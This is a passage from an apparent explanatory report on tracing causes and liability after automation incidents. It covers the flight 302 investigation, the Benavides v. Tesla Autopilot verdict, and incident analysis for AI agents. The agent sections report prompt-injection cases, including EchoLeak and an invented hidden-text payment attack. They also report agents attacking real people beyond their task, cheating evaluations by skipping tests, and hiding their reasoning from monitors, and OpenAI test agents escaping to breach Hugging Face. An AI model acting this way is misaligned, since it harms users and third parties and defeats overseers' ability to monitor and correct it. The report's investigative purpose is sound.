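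Ethiopia is accused of ignoring the American comments, and the Netherlands of giving in to them. A foreign board can't exclude the manufacturer because it needs the company's help to understand the plane, much as the NTSB needed Ford's help to read the carmaker's modules. But it can publish the company's comments, and the studies it commissions from experts, alongside its report. Annex 13 already provides for appending another state's comments, and a similar rule for commissioned studies would have made the disagreement about flight 1951 public in 2010.

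### What the accounts have in common

In all of these cases the investigators agreed about most of what happened and disagreed about which parts to emphasise. They agreed partly because they worked from the same data. The BEA read flight 302's recorders in France under Ethiopian authority, with the NTSB, Boeing, the FAA and the European regulator taking part. The flight data recorder had no entry for MCAS. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, investigators identified each activation from other readings, such as the autopilot being off, the flaps being up and the stabiliser moving at 0.27 degrees a second. None of the boards disputes that MCAS activated.

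The factual disputes concern things the recorder did not capture, such as whether the warnings about airspeed and altitude appeared. Boeing's calculations indicated that they did, and the BEA concluded from the pilots' silence that the crew had probably not noticed them. The recorder also could not show what broke the sensor. The BEA relied on tests by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in blaming a bird, but the NTSB (2023) also said the evidence did not support Ethiopia's finding of an electrical fault. More complete recording would have settled some of these disputes, but not whether the crew or the design mattered more.

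The boards' recommendations differ less than their statements of cause. Ethiopia's interim report endorsed all seven of the NTSB's 2019 recommendations, and its final report repeated the request that Boeing consider every alert a failure might set off. But the difference in emphasis still affected what Ethiopia asked of Ethiopian Airlines, which was only to follow up on its questions to manufacturers. If the Ethiopian investigators had accepted the French criticism, they would presumably also have asked the airline to check that its pilots understood safety bulletins, which would be worth doing even if Boeing deserved all the blame.

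## How courts turn causes into shares of liability

A civil jury has to quantify each party's responsibility for a crash, whereas the investigators of flight 302 could argue about the crew's part without quantifying it. Under a rule called comparative fault, the jury assigns each person or company that contributed to an injury a percentage of the responsibility, and the percentages help decide who pays what. In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a death in a crash involving Autopilot. This was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

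### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, along a two-lane rural road that led to a T-junction. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the undisputed facts. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on such a road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph while the car steered. He dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

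The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them or brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert, which a driver looking at the floor could not see.

McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that it was his job to stop. But he also testified that he had expected a car on Autopilot to stop for a parked vehicle. He settled with the plaintiffs before the trial (WYSU, 2025), so the jury heard only the case against Tesla.

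### What each side argued

Angulo and the Benavides family had to show that a product defect helped cause the crash. A product defect is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Judge Beth Bloom had thrown out claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025), so the trial was about the design and the warnings.

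*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests measure the product against what was known and possible when the company made it.

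The law thus tells jurors what to compare the car with, whereas the NTSB chose its own comparisons in the BlueCruise report.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on a county road, although the owner's manual said its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car monitored McGee's hands on the wheel and had no camera-based check on his attention.
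- It did not brake for hazards outside its lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The first two defects are close to those the NTSB asked Tesla to fix in 2017, after the Williston crash.

Their best evidence was probably McGee's own record. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which it locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the changes in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot before the crash.

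Tesla responded that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that McGee was telling the car to go by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded part of this. Cummings could not be certain that, without Autopilot, McGee would have left his phone alone. Alan Moore, another of their experts, accepted that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign.

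Tesla cited tests that it said showed that none of the most advanced 2019 vehicles could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Such tests can show whether a car would have stopped itself, but not whether a different design would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. Tesla also objected that the plaintiffs had not named a comparable car with all the features they wanted. But General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, had two of them, a camera that monitored the driver and a restriction to mapped highways. Tesla's argument is stronger on the third feature, braking for objects outside the car's lane, because a car that does this may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Moore also never firmly said that the emergency braking should have worked in this crash.

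A map restriction would have made McGee steer, giving him more reason to look up. Nobody can know whether he would have looked up, but a civil jury needs to find only that a defect more likely than not contributed to the harm. That is a lower threshold than the 66% likelihood that Australian investigators use.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have crucial data on the crash. A hacker the plaintiffs hired found the data on a chip they had recovered from the car. Tesla later said in court that it had the data.

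The plaintiffs told the jury that this was a cover-up, which Tesla denies. According to Tesla's motion, the judge had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. She let them present the issue anyway, then ruled near the end of the trial that it had no bearing on punitive damages, but they could still argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

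Tesla's complaint is reasonable, because what a company does with data after a crash can't have caused the crash, and the plaintiffs' experts had the data by the trial. Cummings, who was not on the jury, told the press she thought it had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. But the families got the data only because they had the chip and someone able to read it. The NTSB read Ford's encrypted modules with Ford's help, which a plaintiff can hardly count on from a company it is suing.

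### How 33% became $243 million

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Of this, $70 million was for Angulo, and the rest was for the Benavides side in two awards of $35 million and $24 million. Tesla owed 33% of each:

| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Benavides, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
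| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Not reduced |
| Tesla's bill | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% share came to about $86 million, which Tesla does not have to pay. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, and the court did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault.

The jury's percentage is the same kind of judgement as the NTSB's ordering of causes, though it looks more exact, and jurors publish no findings to support it. They did not have to say which defect persuaded them, or why they chose 33% and not 20% or 50%. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million. Even so, the punitive award, which did not depend on the percentage, makes up more than four-fifths of the damages against Tesla. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

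### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states have asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

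Much of the money depends on how the court reads one Florida statute, which generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation "awarded". Tesla reads this as three times its own $42.57 million share, or $127.71 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. If the cap is based on the whole $129 million, it is $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages. Tesla points out that on the second reading, a company 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would pay $3,000 in compensation and could owe $900,000 in punitive damages. The two sides also made an agreement before the trial about limiting punitive damages, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and they disagree in the same way about how to read it.

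Tesla's more ambitious argument is that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, since they require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court held that the estate of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, could not even seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry standards. A federal court applying Florida law normally has to follow such a ruling. Judge Bloom distinguished the Banner case because the evidence before her included Tesla's knowledge of the dangers and other manufacturers' ability to avoid them. Tesla replies that Banner's estate had offered much the same evidence. The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict.

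Another argument against the punitive award, made in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), is that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker because a company that contributed little to a crash can still have behaved very recklessly.

### Other Autopilot trials

Tesla had done better with earlier juries. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury cleared it over a non-fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that later that year Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family over the Mountain View crash just before trial.

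These few trials are weak evidence of how juries would treat Autopilot crashes in general, because most cases end in settlement or dismissal. Benavides differs in part because the plaintiffs had been standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. When a driver or a driver's family sues, the driver's share of the fault counts against the claim. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred anyone more than half at fault from recovering damages in a negligence suit. Under that rule, McGee, whom the jury found 67 percent at fault, would have recovered nothing if he had been the one injured.

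### The reports a jury may not see

The plaintiffs wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report on the Williston crash, in which the board said that Autopilot's design contributed to the driver's overreliance. They could not, because federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)) bars the use of any part of a board accident report as evidence in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report".

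The plaintiffs argued that the statute covered only suits over the same accident, and that the Williston crash was a different accident from theirs. In its *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), the district court answered that the "matter" the statute refers to could just as easily be the alleged design defect. It also refused to let them use even the factual parts of the board's report.

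The jury could still learn about the Williston crash. The court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) distinguishes the board's own report, which the statute bars, from its investigators' factual reports, which contain no finding of cause and which courts admit. The plaintiffs could therefore present Williston, Delray Beach and a crash in Japan as evidence that Tesla knew drivers were losing attention. The judge also let them use crashes from an NHTSA report, but only to show what Tesla knew.

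Courts give two main reasons for barring the NTSB's reports from civil lawsuits. Congress wanted juries to reach their own conclusions, and it wanted the board to write freely about safety without worrying about how lawyers might use its words. If the reports could decide lawsuits, companies would also have a much stronger motive to influence them, which is a serious concern because the NTSB relies on those companies for technical help.

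The bar on using the board's conclusions in court keeps jurors from hearing what the one investigator with no stake in the verdict concluded. They hear instead from experts paid by the parties, and a family may struggle to afford experts as good as the manufacturer's. Manufacturers also take part in the fact-finding behind the reports that juries can see, so even with the bar, a company worried about a lawsuit has reason to care which facts those reports include. The bar still seems worth keeping, because companies would tell the board less if they feared its conclusions could be used against them in court. But its value to the public depends on investigators publishing their facts in full.

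### Criminal cases against drivers

A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and it can't find that person one-third guilty. The defendants in fatal crashes involving automation have mostly been the people in the driver's seat.

Prosecutors in Arizona charged the operator of Uber's test car with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. The Tesla's driver pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

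Neither case went to trial, so no jury considered whether a driver's reliance on automation makes a lapse less criminal. The pending homicide case over the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash may not settle this either, because the driver's alcohol level is likely to matter more to a jury than the design of her car.

Prosecutors charged no company in any of these three cases. Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain in detail. One likely reason is that a case against the driver is easier to prove. The law treats the person supervising the car as its driver, so that person's duty is clear, and the evidence is often on video. To convict a company, prosecutors would generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its conduct was criminally negligent or worse, even though many people may have made the design decisions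 over several years. Federal prosecutors did pursue Cruise, but for a false report about its crash, which is much easier to prove than a criminally careless design.

### Deciding in advance who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles some of these questions before a crash happens. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

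While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over and gives enough time, the immunity ends when that time runs out, whether or not the user has responded. For journeys that need no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on responsibilities for the trip.

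Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to wait for companies to settle any dispute over their shares of liability.

The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information about its vehicles or give false safety information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. Under the Act, the Secretary of State appoints inspectors who investigate incidents to find and reduce risks and have no role in establishing blame. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they resemble a small safety board for automated vehicles.

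The immunity would not have helped McGee or the drivers in the Ford crashes, because their cars had only partial automation and they would still have been ordinary drivers under the Act. The most relevant part of the Act for cars like theirs is a ban on marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it has no authorisation to do so. The Act is therefore clearest where the division of labour is already fairly clear, and it leaves the shared driving of Level 2 largely to existing law.

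Most of these provisions also depend on detailed regulations. The Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot schemes for self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British courts will not test the immunity before then.

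## How causes could be traced when an AI agent does harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to carry out a task in many steps. When an agent does harm, investigators can ask much the same questions as after a crash but will find it harder to say who was in control. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to find his desktop computer on his network and log in to it, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made changes that left the computer unusable, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

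The NTSB judges a driver by what an attentive person in the same seat would have done. That standard helps little when a person delegated a task to an AI agent hours earlier and nobody expected him to watch. Investigators can still judge the decision to delegate, including what access he gave the agent and whether it had to ask before doing anything risky. Sometimes no person starts the task. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that start work when an event triggers them and act within seconds, so the only record of their reasoning is what the surrounding software captures.

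Control may also be spread across several organisations. In the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford had designed the automation and held most of the records. With an agent, one company (the developer) builds the AI model, another (the deployer) puts it into a product, and others supply the tools. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and applications, so no single organisation can see them all.

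The same model can also run in thousands of places at once. Waymo's driving software can too, but Waymo operates its own cars, while each deployer can give a model different instructions and tools. A weakness in the model might therefore cause harm in one office but not another. Investigators have to separate what all the copies share from what was specific to one of them.

### Three groups of causes

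Ezell and colleagues draw on human factors research, which explains an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same wherever it runs: its training data, the feedback it received, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Uber's removal of one safeguard after another had a similar effect in Tempe.

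Contextual factors are specific to the job the agent was doing. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or give the agent more access than it needs, or the information the agent reads may be false or malicious.

An agent makes a cognitive error when it overlooks something (observation), misjudges what it means (understanding), chooses a bad course of action (decision-making) or carries out a good one badly (execution). A coding agent asked to add payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own insecure card form, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues stress that they use these labels to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

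An agent's cognitive errors are closest to the harm, much like a driver's failure to brake, but in this framework they arise from system and contextual factors. The NTSB could justify ranking the driver's error first because supervising the car was the driver's job. That argument doesn't apply to an agent, which has no legal duties and can't be held responsible. The framework is a list of hypotheses to test, in which some causes fit in two groups, and it doesn't provide another way to rank them.

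### The evidence investigators would need

To test those hypotheses, Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, written reasoning, tool calls, results from filters | All three groups of causes |
| System documentation and access | Model version, change logs, training methods, scaffolding code, permission to run the model | Mainly system factors, though access also allows reruns |
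| Tool information | Permissions, instructions, errors, the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's requests, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but not the second, so without knowing which occurred, outsiders can't judge how complete the repair was.

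The logs may not last long enough to help. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These policies protect privacy, but they could leave an investigator with less data than the airbag module of an ordinary car provides. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters.

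The logs also omit much of what investigators need to know about the companies. Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have records of who approved a change, which risks the organisation had accepted, and how staff could raise concerns. Investigators of the Tempe crash needed similar evidence to explain why Uber had relied on a single operator.

### An invented case

In an invented incident, an office manager asks an agent at 9 a.m. to compare prices for 12 desks and prepare an order for her approval. She then goes into meetings. At 10:40 the agent opens a retailer's web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for AI agents to hold the price by paying a £2,400 deposit into a certain account. The agent pays it. The manager discovers the payment at 4 p.m., after the money has gone.

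| Party | What investigators find | Where they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Planted the instructions | The copy of the page in the activity log |
| Developer | Knew from tests that the model sometimes followed hidden instructions, and advised deployers to have a person approve payments | Test results and system documentation |
| Deployer | Gave the agent access to payments for every task and required no approval | Permissions and change logs |
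| Payment service | Offered an approval step for new recipients but left it off by default | Tool documentation and settings |
| User | Asked for prices and a draft order, not a payment | Her prompt |
| Regulator | Had no rules on payments by agents, and nobody had asked it for any | Published rules and correspondence |

In the terms of the framework, the model's weakness is a system factor, while the hidden text and the unnecessary access to payments are contextual factors. The agent's cognitive error was probably one of understanding, because it treated a stranger's text as part of its task. A statement in the NTSB's form might read:

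> The probable cause of the unauthorised payment was that the agent followed instructions an attacker had hidden in a web page, and the deployer did not require a person to approve payments. The developer contributed by releasing a model with a known tendency to follow such instructions, and the payment service contributed by choosing to leave its approval step off by default.

Only the attacker meant any harm, and police would pursue him. But a safety investigation also has to explain why the attack worked, since there will be other attackers. The statement leaves out the manager because she asked for nothing dangerous and had no reason to expect a payment. It leaves out the regulator because nobody had asked the regulator to act before the incident. If the regulator had ignored a warning about similar payments, the board's reasoning in Delray Beach would support naming it.

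The hardest choice is between the deployer and the developer. The draft ranks the deployer higher because an approval step would stop a payment however cleverly an attacker worded the page, and because the developer's advice was clear. But advice to deployers resembles the warnings in a car's manual, and if the developer knew that many deployers ignored it, it could have foreseen their neglect. An investigator could then reasonably put the developer first.

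An approval step also has a weakness seen in the crash cases. A manager who approves 50 harmless payments a day may approve the next one without reading it, and investigators might then blame her much as School Bus Fleet blamed Waymo's remote worker. Without an approval step, the agent may get the blame instead. Elish applies the term "moral crumple zone" to humans, but a headline blaming "AI error" could protect the companies' reputations just as well.

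### Running the event again

The draft assumes that each safeguard would have made a difference. Crash investigators can rarely test such an assumption directly. Volvo could simulate how its brakes would have performed in the Tempe crash, but nobody could repeat the drive 200 times with the same operator. Investigators of an agent incident may be able to run nearly that test by restoring the situation just before the harmful act, changing one thing and letting the same model continue.

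*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this procedure to test explanations of why agents fail at tasks. Someone identifies the step where the run went wrong and proposes a different action. The environment returns to its state just before that step, the new action replaces the original, and the agent continues alone. Several replays show how often the agent now succeeds. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that ReplayRCA also runs a control that keeps the original action. The control matters because an agent might succeed on a second attempt by luck.

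Investigators must run each test many times because the same model can act differently in identical situations. Suppose they rerun the invented payment case 200 times unchanged, and the agent pays in 12 runs, or 6%. They then add a filter that removes invisible text from web pages, and the agent pays in 2 of 200 runs, or 1%. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 200), or about 1.8 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 8.6 points for the difference, so the filter very probably helps.

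If the filter never causes a payment that would not have happened anyway, the chance that it would have prevented this particular payment is about five in six, or 83%. That exceeds the 66% that Australian investigators require. But the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 96%, because the estimate depends heavily on the two payments that occurred with the filter on. Investigators would need more reruns to apply the Australian standard.

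The rate also helps investigators judge what a company should have known. A deployer who tested the agent on the same page 20 times before launch would have had a 29% chance of never seeing a payment. Twenty clean tests would therefore be a poor defence for a company that planned to run the agent thousands of times.

A real incident shows how uneven such behaviour can be. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.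 That apparently leaves one case in 79 runs of the other models, which suggests that something about Mythos 5 mattered but doesn't show what it was.

### Why the transcript alone is not enough

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that a real person maintained. In the transcript, which records the run's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs, Mythos 5 wrote that this person was a simulated part of the test. A reader might conclude that a false belief caused the attack and that better information would have prevented it.

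Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can continue. They recreated the summary from just before the attack, edited it to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

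After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Missing information therefore seems a poor explanation for the attacks. The lack of an explicit prohibition seems a better one, though it doesn't explain those three.

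Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the view that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers' projects have one too. The researchers think training that rewards finishing tasks may be responsible, but say their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. In Ezell's terms, they had good activity logs and could run the model, but lacked part of the system documentation.

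Many studies of agent failures ask a person or another model to read finished transcripts and label what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a reader can't distinguish an event that caused the failure from one that merely happened alongside it. They want anyone who blames an earlier event in a run to restore the agent to the same point, change only that event and see what happens. This standard is demanding, and a careful reading may have to be enough for minor incidents. For serious ones the standard seems right, because the wrong explanation would lead to the wrong repair.

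### When a rerun differs from the original

A rerun is reliable only if it accurately copies the original situation, which is difficult because web pages change, accounts close and tools get updates. Even a copy that seems perfect can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

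This experiment shows that investigators can't confirm a reconstruction just by checking that its copies agree. They have to compare it with the original log. The experiment doesn't show that such an omission would change what an agent does, because no AI model took part and the final results of the runs were the same despite the differences. If 200 unchanged reruns never reproduce the harmful act, either the act was very rare or the reconstruction lacks something important.

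The model involved may also no longer be available. Investigators can keep a wrecked car for years, but most companies use AI models that run on a developer's servers, and the developer can replace or retire them. A newer version might have different weaknesses, so testing it would reveal little about the incident. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to identify the exact version and its settings, and developers to give investigators secure access to that version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that even with this access, investigators may be unable to replay an incident exactly on a hosted model.

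Unlike wreckage, a model can also recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the AISI incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model might attack a target it believes is fake but not a real one, so a rerun could make it look worse than it is.

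The error can also go the other way, making a fix look more effective than it is. In those scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. An investigator who used reruns to check a company's fix would have the same problem.

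### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can use this text somewhat as they use a cockpit voice recording. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears there before it shows in the agent's actions. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. From the tool calls alone, an investigator would have seen that the agent skipped the tests but might have taken this for an oversight.

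A cockpit recording captures what the pilots said, which may not be everything they thought. An AI agent's written reasoning may also be incomplete, and it may not reflect the process that produced the act. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues describe a study in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating instead.

Omissions from the text are especially hard to interpret, like the pilots' silence on flight 302. In the AISI reruns, models wrote about possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the possibility of harm may have played no part in the process, or may have played a part without appearing in the text.

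Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving something out of what they do write when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some of these changes have come faster than AISI expected.

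The text is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the AISI incident at all without it, though they had no clear way to verify it. Investigators should treat it as a witness's account and check it against other records, as was done with the Uber operator's claim about her tablet. If an agent writes that it checked a bank account's owner, the tool calls will show whether it did. Because the model's earlier text is part of the input to its next step, investigators can also change a sentence, rerun the agent and see whether the act changes, which they could not do with a pilot's words.

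### Looking across incidents

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, which reconstructs one event, from the analysis of many incidents to find recurring causes. Analyzing many incidents requires comparable records, which public databases rarely have because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes of the same vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database might give both crashes the same labels for harm and technical cause, although the faults would need different repairs.

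*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving agents, each labelled by the agent's role, the mechanism and the outcome. In 336 of them, an agent built on a generative model took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that this percentage doesn't measure the danger of using an agent, because many records come from researchers demonstrating a flaw.

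Records of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, would help fill the gap, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them. Automated monitoring won't catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Because a model runs as many copies, investigators could have far more near misses to study than road crash investigators do. In the invented case, the developer might search its logs and find that 3,000 agents had opened the attacker's page and 180 had paid. Investigators could then compare the instructions, permissions and filters of the agents that paid with those of the 2,820 that did not. The logs record real use, so there is no simulation for the model to recognise, but deployers who added filters may also have been more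 careful in other ways. Investigators would probably need AI help to read that many logs, some of them thousands of steps long, as did those who used it to investigate a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether such a repeated failure counts as one incident or many. If the developer files a single report, a flaw that cost 180 offices money could look as rare as one that affected a single office. If each office files its own, a database might show 180 separate mistakes by 180 deployers, and perhaps nobody would examine the model they all used.

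## How the 2026 OpenAI agent incident was investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its servers and copied some of its private code and data. No safety board was responsible for investigating the incident, so OpenAI did so itself and invited outside researchers to examine part of it.

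### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face gave the first account on 16 July, when it disclosed a security incident. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of its own incident. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

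On 21 July, OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and an "even more capable" model that it was still testing (WNYC, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI then promised that a technical report would follow a review with external advisers. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a fuller account of its own. On 5 August, OpenAI presented some of its findings at Black Hat, a security conference.

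OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report on how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had used their work in its own. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than if the teams had worked separately.

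OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings. It had hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep an expert's work confidential in later lawsuits.

### What the outsiders agreed to investigate

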